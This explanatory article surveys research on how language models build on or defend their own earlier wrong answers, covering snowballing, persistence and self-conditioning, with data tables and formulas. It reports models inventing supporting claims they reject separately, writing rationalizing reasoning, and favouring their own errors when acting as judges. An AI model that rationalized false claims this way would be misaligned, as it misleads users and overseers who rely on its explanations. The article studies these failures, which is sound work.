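# Error snowballing and persistence with earlier wrong answers in multi-turn conversations with language models

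## How a language model reads its own earlier answers

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that companies have trained to continue a conversation between a user and an assistant. In conversations of several turns (messages from either side), a model that has made a false statement often builds on it or defends it in later replies, even when it rejects the same statement if asked about it separately. Models also tend to answer in full before the user has finished explaining a request, and they often fail to correct themselves without outside help. Researchers have been measuring these behaviors since 2023 but still disagree about the cause, which could be a tendency to stay consistent with the model's own statements, a tendency to follow whatever text is in front of it, or a habit learned in training.

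### One token at a time

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or single characters. For Claude a token averages about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. To write a reply, the model computes a probability for every token it could write next, given all the text so far. The software around it picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole reply with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$ is therefore a product:

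$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid c,\, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

A language model's context is all the text it receives when it writes its next words, including its own earlier turns. Each token the model writes joins the context for every later token, and the model cannot erase it. It can write "that was wrong" later, but the wrong words stay in the context. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) base their account of snowballing on this in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They argue that once a model has opened its reply with "Yes" or "No", a coherent explanation has to agree with that first word.

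How the software picks a token depends on a setting, the temperature. If the model gives token $i$ a score $z_i$, then at temperature $T$ the token's probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The lower the temperature, the more the choice concentrates on the top-scoring tokens. Temperature 0 means always taking the most probable token, which researchers call greedy decoding. Zhang and colleagues used this setting for their main experiments. It makes results easier to repeat, though Anthropic warns that identical inputs can still produce different outputs. Anthropic's newest models no longer offer the option, and its developer documentation page *Thinking* lists more than a dozen that reject any temperature except the default. Measuring how often one of those models makes a given mistake requires asking the same question many times and counting the errors.

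### The transcript as memory

A model's parameters, the numbers set by training, don't change during a conversation, and the model generates each reply from the text alone. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes every request as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* says that developers always send the full history. So when a user writes a third message, the application sends the first two messages and their replies along with it, and the model uses all five to generate its next reply.

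Both companies now also offer to store the conversation on their own servers, so the developer doesn't have to resend it. The old turns still go into the model, and OpenAI bills them as input each time. Some products shorten the history. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes coding tools that summarize early turns when space runs short, and memory tools that save notes in external files. These summaries and notes affect a reply only when the software puts them back into the context as text. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the context window to a "working memory".

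Researchers call the text a model wrote in earlier turns the assistant history. The model receives it in the same form as the rest of the context, with no separate record that, for example, a date in an earlier answer was a guess. Any sign of that uncertainty has to come from what the model recomputes when it processes the text again.

### How the model's turns differ from the user's

A language model receives a chat as one sequence of tokens. A chat template, which is a formatting script that comes with the model, converts the messages into that sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains the process for a widely used library of open models. The developer supplies a list of messages, each with the role "user", "assistant", or "system" (for standing instructions). The template joins the messages and adds marker tokens to show where each turn begins or ends and whose it is. The markers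 differ between models, even between two chat models that different teams built from the same original model. At the end, the template usually adds the marker that opens an assistant turn, and the model continues from there. If that marker is missing, some models continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

The role is only a label, and whoever writes the message list can put any text under "assistant". Anthropic tells developers that earlier turns need not have come from Claude. This makes it easy for experimenters to change the history a model reads. Huang and colleagues prepared several versions of the history of real conversations. One kept every assistant reply, another replaced each reply with the words "Response provided", and another replaced each with a one-sentence summary. Two more kept only the latest exchange or only the current question. Comparing the replies that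 follow shows what the old answers contributed. In the main experiment, the old replies came from the recorded conversations, so the models under test were mostly reading answers that some other model had written.

Other researchers write a mistake into the assistant's turn themselves. This lets them choose the mistake and its position, and put the same sentence in a user turn for comparison. But the model may not treat the planted sentence as its own. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a closely related question in 25 open-weight models. They put the same text in an assistant, a user or a system message and changed nothing else. In 13 of the models, the internal representations distinguished the assistant version from the other two, regardless of who had written the text.

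Seven of those 13 could also report the difference. When asked who wrote the message, Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with probability 0.77 when the text carried the assistant label and at most 0.07 when it did not. In six of the seven models, Li and colleagues then copied a small part of the internal pattern for assistant text onto a user message, which made each model more likely to identify the message as its own. This is mostly reassuring for studies that inject errors into assistant turns, since the label largely determines whether these models treat text as their own. But 12 of the 25 models showed neither the internal mark nor the recognition, so a result about "the model's own words" in one model may not carry over to another. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, that some recent models sometimes detect that an earlier assistant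 turn was not theirs.

### What training adds

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text, almost all of it written by others. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) points out that the model is never exposed to the consequences of its own output at this stage, so nothing trains it to treat its own words as special. It learns how documents continue, and a document that states a date on one line usually agrees with it on the next.

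The result is a base model, which continues text well but answers questions unreliably. Developers then fine-tune it on example conversations in the chat format. Next, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies and training makes replies like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from people who rank replies or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. In both stages, developers typically train the model to produce only the assistant's messages, with the user's messages serving as context.

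G. and Lindsey looked for the effect of these later training stages on the model's confidence. They measured entropy, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on a few next tokens and high when the probability is spread over many. A chat version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had lower entropy when reading its own replies than when reading four other models' replies to the same questions, and lower still when the text was in the assistant's turn. The base model showed almost no such gap. In another model, OLMo-3, whose developers publish a copy from each training stage, the gap first appeared after fine-tuning on examples, and only in the assistant's turn. The stages after that widened the gap and extended it to text outside the assistant's turn.

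Later training makes a model more confident when it continues its own text, but entropy alone can't establish whether this makes it defend a mistake. The gap was also close to zero in models of about 2 billion parameters. G. and Lindsey attribute part of the gap to the model's own text containing few tokens to which it would have assigned low probability, since a more predictable context leads to more confident predictions. If that is right, a mistake written by an experimenter may leave the model slightly less confident than one of its own would, and experiments with injected errors could understate how strongly a model persists in its real ones.

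### Thinking, and what happens to it afterwards

Reasoning models write out their thinking at length before they answer. In this thinking, a model can try an approach, check an intermediate result and abandon a path that fails before committing to anything in the reply. The answer depends on the thinking tokens in the same way as on any other earlier tokens.

A model's reasoning tokens may be gone by the next turn. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, in a version from June 2026 that covers GPT-5.5, describes a conversation in which messages and replies carry over from step to step but reasoning tokens do not. Some newer OpenAI models have a setting that keeps them. Anthropic deletes the thinking from finished turns in older Claude models but keeps it by default in Opus models from 4.5 onwards, Sonnet models from 4.6 onwards and the rest of its current range. If a model wavers between two years in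 its thinking and picks the wrong one, deleting the thinking leaves only a plain statement of the wrong year, with no sign that the other was considered. Keeping the thinking also preserves the doubt and the bad argument that led to the wrong choice.

Keeping a model's thinking in the conversation also limits what experimenters can do. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a block of thinking on the newest Claude models is valid only with the exact messages that came before it. If an experimenter changes an earlier message, the system either returns an error or drops the thinking that followed. Experimenters also can't give Claude models from 4.6 onwards a half-written final reply to complete. They can still invent a complete earlier turn, but it will have no genuine thinking behind it, unlike the past answers these models normally see.

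### Four things that can happen to a wrong date

Suppose a user asks when the Eiffel Tower opened, and the model answers 1899 instead of 1889. The user then asks what event it opened for, and mentions having read that the event marked a hundred years since the French Revolution of 1789.

The first reply on its own is an isolated error. The model may lack the fact, or it may have sampled the wrong tokens by chance. The error would have stayed isolated if the user had asked about the tower's height instead and the model had given the right figure.

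But the second reply might be that the tower opened for the Paris World's Fair of 1899. Paris held fairs in 1889 and 1900, but not in 1899, so the model has made a second false claim that supports the first. This is snowballing if the model rejects the second claim when someone asks about it separately, and otherwise it is only another error.

The reply might instead repeat that the tower opened in 1899 and invent nothing new. A hundred years after 1789 is 1889, so the context now contains enough information to correct the date, and keeping it anyway is called persistence. Persistence can occur together with snowballing, as it would in the reply about the fair of 1899.

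The fourth possibility is a correct revision, in which the model gives 1889 and withdraws 1899. A reply that mentions the fair of 1889 but doesn't mention 1899 is harder to classify. The new answer is right, but the transcript now contains two dates, and the model could draw on either in the third turn.

### Why "the model knows better" needs a separate session

The claim that the model knows the 1899 date for the fair is wrong is a prediction about what it would answer if it had not already written that date. Asking again in the same conversation cannot test this prediction, because the wrong date is still in the context and may influence the new answer as it influenced the last one. Zhang and colleagues therefore took each false claim from the model's explanation and asked the same model about it in a new session. For instance, they asked whether a number that the model had given as a factor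 of a prime really divides it. If the model did not reject the claim in the new session, they did not count the claim as snowballed.

The method has three weaknesses. Judging a stated claim is easier than producing the right fact unprompted, so a rejection in the new session does not prove that the model would have produced 1889 by itself. A model that tends to answer "No" to everything would also reject the false claim, so it helps to mix in true ones. And unless the software always picks the most probable token, a single answer might be luck. If the model answers in nine out of ten new sessions that Paris held no fair in 1899, its earlier claim is hard to attribute to missing knowledge. If it gives that answer in only five, it may be uncertain, and the first conversation shows much less about how its own earlier words influenced it.

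## False explanations the model can recognize as false

Zhang and colleagues introduced the term snowballing in their 2023 paper and measured the behavior as a fraction:

$$\text{snowballing rate}=\frac{\text{wrong answers whose supporting claim the model rejects in a new session}}{\text{all wrong answers}}$$

The paper opens with an example in which GPT-4 was asked whether 9677 is prime. GPT-4 answered no and gave 13 × 745 as the factorization, but that product is 9685, and 9677 is prime. In a new session, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. The researchers interpret this as evidence that GPT-4 could do the arithmetic and made the false claim to stay consistent with its initial "no".

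### Three sets of 500 questions

The researchers wanted questions where a wrong answer would bring with it a specific claim that is easy to check. They wrote 500 yes/no questions of each of three kinds:

- **Primes.** Is this number prime? All 500 numbers are primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so the right answer is always yes, and a model that says no should offer a false factorization.
- **Senators.** Did any US senator represent this state and attend this college? The researchers removed every pair for which such a senator existed, so the right answer is always no.
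- **Flights.** Given a list of 12 one-way flights among 14 cities, can a traveler get from one named city to another? The right answer is again always no.

For example, GPT-4 gave a route from city F to city I through H, K, G and B. Four of the five flights were on the list, but GPT-4 falsely claimed the one from K to G, which connected the cities reachable from F to the cities that lead to I. In a new session, with the list in the context again, GPT-4 answered that there was no direct flight from K to G.

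Every wrong answer came with a justification. The researchers extracted the false flights from the replies by hand and used ChatGPT to extract the factors and the senators' names. They checked ChatGPT's work on 30 replies per task and found no mistakes. They then asked the same model about each claim in a new session. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues published a later version of the paper that added the open model Llama 2 70B and a rerun of the two OpenAI models. Each cell below gives the number of wrong answers out of 500, followed by the share of them in which the model rejected its own supporting claim.

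| Model | Flights | Primes | Senators |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), spring 2023 | 410; 96.6% | 339; 36.9% | 153; 68.6% |
| GPT-4, spring 2023 | 442; 94.3% | 374; 92.5% | 435; 74.3% |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 487; 97.3% | 248; 86.7% | 265; 97.0% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), March 2024 | 485; 95.7% | 473; 99.4% | 371; 77.1% |
| GPT-4, March 2024 | 381; 93.4% | 494; 96.8% | 263; 90.1% |

In the 2023 runs, GPT-4 answered 16.6% of all questions correctly and ChatGPT 39.87%. Averaged over the three tasks, GPT-4 rejected 87.03% of its own false claims and ChatGPT 67.37%. ChatGPT's rate varied widely by task. It confirmed most of the false factors it had given, so most of its errors about primes were not snowballing. Its senator figure also seems to be wrong, because the paper gives 68.6% beside a count of 98 out of 153, which is 64.1%. If the count is right, ChatGPT's average should be about 65.9%.

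### Why a wrong answer leads to a false explanation

Zhang and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect these results. Their argument has four premises:

1. The model gives its answer before its explanation.
2. The question is too hard to answer in one step, so the answer is sometimes wrong.
3. The answer stays in the context.
4. A coherent explanation has to fit the answer.

If all four hold, the model will sometimes produce false claims that it would not have made without the wrong answer before them.

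The models usually answered before explaining. GPT-4 began 95.67% of its replies with "Yes" or "No", and ChatGPT began 98.40% that way. Many of the remaining replies also gave an answer within the first few words, for instance with "There is no record of".

The claim about difficulty rests on a result in complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. A transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce one token, however hard the question is. In 2023 William Merrill, one of the paper's authors, and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with limited numerical precision can solve only a restricted class of problems in one such step. This class, called TC⁰, roughly contains the problems that split into many small parts that can be worked on at the same time. Finding a route doesn't seem to split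 up like that, because the cities a traveler can reach in three flights depend on the cities reachable in two. If standard conjectures in complexity theory are right, neither route-finding nor testing for primes is in TC⁰. A model can still solve such problems by writing out intermediate steps, since each new token gives it another pass through the layers, but a model that starts with "No" has answered after only one pass.

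The theorem describes what happens as inputs grow, and the researchers note that it applies only above some level of difficulty. It doesn't establish that five-digit numbers or 14 cities are above that level. There are only about two thousand primes between 1,000 and 20,000, few enough for a large model to memorize in principle. The theorem also doesn't cover the senator questions, because they require a search through remembered biographies. The claim that all three kinds of question were too hard for GPT-4 to answer in one step is therefore mostly an inference from how often it got them wrong.

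GPT-4 said that New Hampshire once had a senator who had attended the University of Pennsylvania, and it named John P. Hale. It correctly wrote that Hale graduated from Bowdoin College, but then added an invented claim that fit its "yes", that he later attended the University of Pennsylvania Law School. In the new session, GPT-4 answered that Hale's alma mater was Bowdoin and not Pennsylvania. Counting this as recognition of the error is slightly generous, because someone can graduate from one college and study law at another.

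Nothing in the argument makes snowballing inevitable, and in a few cases the researchers did see GPT-4 admit that its first answer was wrong.

### Reasoning first, and other attempted fixes

If the errors start with answering too early, asking for the reasoning first should help. Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to each question. Across the three question sets, GPT-4's errors fell from 1,251 to 58 and ChatGPT's from 902 to 141. Both models answered every senator question correctly. Llama 2's error rate hardly changed, going from 66.67% to 66.87%.

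The number of snowballed replies from GPT-4 fell from 1,086 to 55. Of its 58 remaining errors, 55 still snowballed. The average rate across the two tasks was 94.90%, but it describes a small number of cases.

The errors that remained show that snowballing can also start in the middle of the reasoning, before the model has given a final answer. In one reply, ChatGPT wrote that a traveler in city E had three options, when there were only two flights from E. It then listed three flights, including a nonexistent one to city C, and relied on that flight in its next step. In a separate session, ChatGPT identified the flight as invalid.

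The prompt helped much less when each question contained three problems, such as three numbers to test or three pairs of cities. GPT-4 got 56.87% of these questions wrong, and in 77.73% of those cases it separately rejected its supporting claim. For ChatGPT the figures were 60.20% and 66.53%. When the researchers read the replies, they found the models again committing to answers before working them out. (The paper's sample question for the new prime set includes 2171, which is 13 × 167, so some of these questions may carry the wrong label.)

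Changing how the software picks tokens made little difference. At a temperature of 0.9, GPT-4's error rate was 81.67%, compared with 83.40% at temperature 0, and it still recognized 84.87% of its false claims. The researchers also tried beam search on Llama 2, keeping ten candidate replies in progress and preferring those most probable as a whole. In theory, this could favor a reply that reasons before answering over one that starts with a wrong "No". Errors on primes fell from 248 to 176, but errors on senators rose from 265 to 365, and the total was exactly 1,000 out of 1,500 with or without beam search.

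The researchers suspected that the training text is part of the cause. People revise their drafts before publishing, so published text contains few examples of a writer retracting an earlier sentence. The researchers proposed training on examples that contain a wrong solution, an admission that it is wrong, and then the right one.

### Did the model know?

The test doesn't support the conclusion that GPT-4 knew 9677 was prime and said otherwise. Showing that 9677 is prime by trial division requires ruling out all 25 primes up to 97, and rejecting 13 rules out only one of them. Likewise, checking one flight against a list is much easier than searching the whole network, and recalling where Hale studied is easier than going through every senator from New Hampshire.

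Theory and later experiments both support this distinction between checking and producing answers. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) considers a model that judges answers by how much training has raised their probability. It proves that the model can judge accurately even if training has raised the probability of correct answers by no more than a constant factor. If that probability started out tiny, it can stay tiny, so the model can accurately judge answers that it would almost never write.

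Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught invented facts to open models from four families and tested them after every round of training. The models consistently learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. GPT-5.4 shows a similar gap on real facts. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right half the time, but when given a score to check, it accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. Raising the model's reasoning effort did not close the gap.

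This objection doesn't rule out snowballing, because the definition requires only that the model reject the supporting claim, not that it knew the right answer to the original question. A more serious problem is that the right response to every disputed claim in Zhang and colleagues' second stage was "no", so a model that always answered "no" would have scored 100%.

Davidson and colleagues use a score that corrects for this. Let $\alpha$ be the share of test claims that are false, $A$ the rate at which the model accepts true claims, and $R$ the rate at which it rejects false ones. The corrected score is

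$$U' = (1-\alpha)A + \alpha R - \max(\alpha,\,1-\alpha)$$

The subtracted term is the accuracy a model would get by always giving whichever answer is correct more often. When half the claims are false, a model that judges every claim correctly gets 0.5, and one that always answers "no" gets 0. When all the claims are false, $\alpha = 1$ and the score is $R - 1$, which cannot be above zero. GPT-4's 87.03% is therefore not enough by itself to show that GPT-4 could tell true claims from false ones.

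Some evidence suggests that the models weren't simply answering "no" to every question. The senator test also asked whether the person had represented the state, which was often true, and GPT-4 answers "yes" to that in the paper's examples. It also accepted some false claims. For example, GPT-4 had named Willis Smith of North Carolina as a graduate of Dartmouth College, which he never attended, and in the new session it repeated the error and added a graduation year. ChatGPT's results for primes are harder to interpret. Between 2023 and March 2024, the share of false factors it rejected rose from 36.9% to 99.4%, but its errors about whether numbers were prime also rose, from 339 to 473. A stronger tendency to answer "no" to questions about numbers would explain both changes, while better arithmetic would explain only the first.

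### What one right answer per set conceals

All the questions in each set also have the same right answer. GPT-4 got 16.6% of the questions right, while random guessing would get about half. It evidently tended to answer "not prime", "yes, there was such a senator" and "yes, there is a route". On a balanced set, the same tendency would have produced a score near 50%.

The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* shows how strongly a model can lean toward one answer. It responds to an early report by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou that GPT-4 had become much worse at identifying primes between its March and June 2023 versions. That report, too, had tested only primes. The essay adds a test on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes. The March version called almost every number prime, while the June version called almost every number composite. Even when GPT-4 wrote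 out its reasoning, it typically listed the possible factors and said none divided the number, without doing any of the divisions.

This casts some doubt on the success of step-by-step prompting. Zhang and colleagues ran their tests in April and May 2023, and the prompt cut GPT-4's errors on primes from 374 to 37. If the prompt mainly changed the model's default guess to "prime", a set made up only of primes would show a large improvement even if the model's arithmetic had not improved. This criticism is probably too harsh, because Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in *Analyzing ChatGPT’s Behavior Shifts Over Time*, also report results on a mix of primes and composites, where the March version scored 84% and the June version 51%. The essay's composites had no factors below 30, which makes them harder to identify and may explain part of the disagreement.

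Because the experiment includes no composite numbers, it also can't show what a model does after a correct first answer. For example, 9701 is 89 × 109. If a model correctly answers that 9701 isn't prime but then gives a false factorization, an earlier error can't have caused the false claim. The first answer implies that factors exist, and the model can't produce the right ones. If false factorizations were as common for composites as for primes, their cause would be the need to justify any answer, whether or not it was correct.

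In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) found that models sometimes used an illogical step to reach a correct answer on hard mathematics problems, then classified the same step as illogical in a separate run. So a model can support even a correct answer with reasoning that it would reject when judging it separately.

Another difficulty is that the model has the same gaps and biases in the new session, even without the earlier conversation. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, in a fresh context and without knowing which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, all six were more likely to accept their own errors than those of other models, with odds between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high. If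 this bias also applies to claims about factors and flights, it would lower the measured snowballing rate, since a false claim counts only if the model rejects it in the new session.

### Newer models that think before answering

The argument's first premise does not hold for reasoning models, at least in what they write. The evidence on them comes from related tasks. The best balanced test is another experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, who asked 4,834 comparison questions both ways round. One pair asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina (no), and whether the salt flat is south of the river (yes). Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts and to the second in 126 of 200. In one reply to the first question, it reasoned correctly from the two hemispheres. In one reply to the second, it instead argued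 that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

The researchers flagged a pair of questions when a model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors went in the direction it generally favored on such questions. They flagged 13.49% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, and 1.84% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking. With thinking, Claude's rate was 0.04%, or two pairs, but it rose slightly when Claude had a much larger thinking budget. With that larger budget, Claude invented reasons for a yes or a no on some questions it had previously declined to answer for lack of information.

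In many flagged pairs, the model changed a fact to suit its answer, for instance by giving the same film two different release dates. This resembles snowballing, but the false date comes before the yes-or-no answer it supports, so no earlier false statement in the text can explain it. Arcuschin and colleagues also acknowledge the simpler explanation that different wording may lead a model to recall different facts.

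Whether thinking prevents snowballing depends partly on whether the model has already settled on an answer when it starts thinking. Three studies from 2026 give mixed evidence on this. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of reasoning models to predict whether they would call an external tool. It predicted the choice with high confidence before the visible reasoning was properly under way, in some cases before the first token. When they altered the activity to push the model toward the opposite choice, its behavior flipped in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning often justified the new choice.

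*Why2Speak* (2026) reports a different pattern in a model that decides whether to intervene. With thinking switched off, a similar classifier could read the decision almost perfectly before the model wrote anything. When thinking was on, the classifier did little better than a text-only comparison until near the end of the reasoning, when the decision became readable. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped models partway through their reasoning and found that fewer than 4% of the eventually correct answers were available after the first step.

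The kind of decision may explain the disagreement. A model can choose to call a calculator without doing any arithmetic, so it can make that choice early. But it usually has to work out the factors of a large number, so an early answer would be a guess, which its thinking could then either correct or rationalize.

Reasoning models still invent facts about the material they are given. *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025) tested them on graph-coloring problems, which ask whether each point in a network can get a color so that no two connected points match. Every model whose reasoning was visible sometimes stated a connection that the problem didn't contain, much as GPT-4 had stated a flight from K to G. But many of these replies didn't end with the error that an extra connection would be expected to cause. In a considerable number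 of them, the model noticed the false connection and corrected it while reasoning, though the study did not count these cases systematically.

One false claim may also lead to the next in long factual answers. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that a claim was more likely to be unsupported if the previous claim was, by a factor that rose from 1.08 to 1.71 as model size grew from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, though the larger models made fewer unsupported claims overall. These figures don't include a separate check of whether the model would reject the later claim, so some of this clustering of errors may reflect gaps in knowledge.

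## How past errors raise the rate of new ones

Zhang and colleagues studied false claims that support an earlier false answer. In a task of a hundred steps, past mistakes might also make the model generally more error-prone on later steps, which researchers call self-conditioning. This differs from ordinary compounding, in which a long task fails because it offers many chances to go wrong.

### What a constant error rate predicts

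Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing $t$ steps is $p^t$. To find the length $H_s$ at which the success rate has fallen to $s$, set $p^{H_s} = s$ and take logarithms:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

If a model gets each step right with probability $p = 0.99$, it has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error, since $\ln 0.5 / \ln 0.99 \approx 69$. With $p = 0.999$, the number rises to about 693, so an improvement of less than one percentage point per step makes the feasible task ten times longer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that small gains on short tests can hide large gains on long tasks.

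*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors concentrate on a small number of key tokens and that models routinely correct themselves partway through an output. It disputes an argument, associated with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, that language models are doomed on long outputs. By that argument, with a 1% error rate per token, only 37% of 100-token outputs would be fully correct.

The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and that the model never corrects a mistake. If the model can correct itself, the formula underestimates the chance of success. Self-conditioning breaks the first assumption because it affects how many more mistakes follow the first. It can't change the chance of a flawless run, since the context contains no errors until the first mistake.

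*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough formula for this. If the error rate at each step is a base rate $\bar q$ plus $c$ times the sum of the error rates at all earlier steps, then at step $t$ it is

$$q_t \approx \bar q\,(1+c)^{t-1}$$

With a base rate of 1% and $c = 0.02$, the error rate reaches about 7% by step 100. These values are only an illustration, since the paper doesn't estimate $c$ for any real model.

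Success rates on real tasks don't show whether the error rate rises. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that AI agents have a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task. On that assumption, the task length for 80% success is about a third of the length for 50% success. Later analyses found that the chance of failing seems to fall as a task goes on, and Ord changed position in 2026. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern even if the risk within each task were constant, because attempts at hard tasks fail early and those that last are mostly at easy ones. To measure the effect of past errors, researchers have to vary the errors while keeping the task fixed.

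### Planting mistakes in a running sum

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no outside knowledge or planning, so that only its length would make it hard. They gave each model a dictionary of common five-letter words with values from −99 to 99, then named one or more words per turn and asked for the running total. In the example from their prompt, "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, so the first total is 57. The next two words, "doubt" and "cable", are −64 and −32, which brings the total to −39.

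The researchers scored each update separately from the running total. If a model answers 58 instead of 57 and then −38 instead of −39, its second update counts as correct because it subtracted 96, as it should have. Without this rule, every total after a single slip would be marked wrong, and any model would appear to get worse over time.

They tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, giving them one word per turn and not letting them write out any working. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors, which corresponds to an average accuracy of at most about 95.5% per step. Self-conditioning can't explain this early drop, for the reason given above. It may be partly because the first turn is easier than the rest, since adding a value to zero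 only requires looking the value up.

To isolate the effect of past errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones and varied the share that were wrong. Even when all the earlier replies were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1. The researchers attribute this drop to the length of the context, though the totals also tend to reach three digits by then, which makes the addition harder. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong replies rose. The task and the number of turns were the same in each comparison, so this further fall is good evidence of self-conditioning.

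Larger models stayed accurate over longer conversations but were no more resistant to earlier errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but all three got worse as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest a connection with in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its context. A history full of wrong totals gives the model examples of getting the total wrong, and a model that predicts text better may follow those examples more closely. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) had already noted that a model's internal activity can reveal that its own output is wrong, and speculated that the model might then continue as if producing wrong output were the task.

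A second experiment found the same effect within a single long answer. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) had models translate DNA sequences by swapping A with T and C with G. Each letter of the answer depends only on the matching letter of the input, so an error in one letter is no logical reason for an error in the next. The researchers corrupted or repaired earlier letters and had the model rewrite a later one. Corrupting letters lowered accuracy by more than repairing them raised it, and the correctness of the whole answer so far mattered about twice as much as the correctness of the last ten letters.

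Length also did damage of its own, but 95% of that damage had occurred by about the 67th letter. One alternative explanation is that a model finds its place in the input partly by matching the input against what it has already written. Corrupted letters would then make the model lose its place, which is a narrower problem than a general tendency to continue with errors.

### Why thinking may help

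Qwen3 models can run with thinking on or off. With it on, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same whatever share of the history was wrong, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons:

- Reinforcement learning rewards the model for succeeding at the task, which may weaken its tendency to write whatever is most likely to come next.
- The software deleted the thinking from earlier turns, so the model approached each turn afresh.

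The researchers read the models' thinking and found that the models did not refer back to their earlier answers. All the words the user had named were still in the context, so a model could in principle recalculate the total from the beginning. It couldn't do this in a task where its own earlier reply was the only record of something it needed.

The experiment doesn't show whether the Qwen3 models avoided self-conditioning because they were reasoning models or because their earlier thinking was deleted. Gemma3 models prompted to write out their steps still self-conditioned, but they differed from the Qwen3 models in both respects. They weren't reasoning models, and their earlier working had to stay in the context because they stopped writing out steps without it. If deleting the thinking helps, newer Claude and OpenAI models that can keep it between turns might be more vulnerable. Testing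 the same model with its old thinking kept and then deleted would help separate the two explanations.

Asking the model to check itself was much less effective. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their previous total at every turn and recalculate it if necessary. This helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checks used up the context window, and accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and they sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check. Telling a model to disregard its past answers may not work either. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), a study of dialogues about videos, one Qwen3 vision model's accuracy fell from 58.0% to 54.7% when it was told to ignore earlier answers.

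A sliding window, which keeps only the most recent turns, worked better. With Gemma3 12B, the smaller the window, the longer the model stayed accurate. But a smaller window removes text as well as errors, so this result alone doesn't show which removal helped. It also depends on the task, where the last total and the new word are enough to compute the next total. Real conversations often depend on much older turns. *LEAD* (2026) compared shortening the context with splitting a task into separate steps, and found that isolating the steps improved reliability more than managing the length.

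### How far the running sum generalizes

The running sum has one right answer at each turn and one way to reach it, whereas an agent booking a trip can choose among many actions, vary its plan and undo some of its mistakes. Sinha and colleagues therefore regard success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for reliable long work. They also say their results describe current models and might change with further training.

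The researchers looked for the same pattern in failures that others had already annotated, from three tests of AI agents. They estimated that something similar to self-conditioning appeared in about 20% of failures on GAIA, which tests general assistants, 33% on WebShop, an online shopping test, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. These figures are rough because the researchers searched the annotations for agents that repeated earlier mistakes until they failed, and an agent can also repeat mistakes because it can't find a better approach.

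### Repeating the same wrong answer

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, used more familiar test questions. They wrote a wrong answer into the assistant's turn, repeated the question and the wrong answer up to a set number of times, and then asked the question once more. The user never objected. For comparison, they also ran conversations in which the user suggested the wrong answer.

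One study tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on coding problems that each model had failed on its first try. Five turns of wrong code reduced accuracy by 36% on average, and a wrong suggestion from the user reduced it by 45%. On 43 questions about shapes, the reductions were 37% and 39%. The harm was about as large when the wrong answer came from the user, so it doesn't seem to depend on the model treating the answer as its own.

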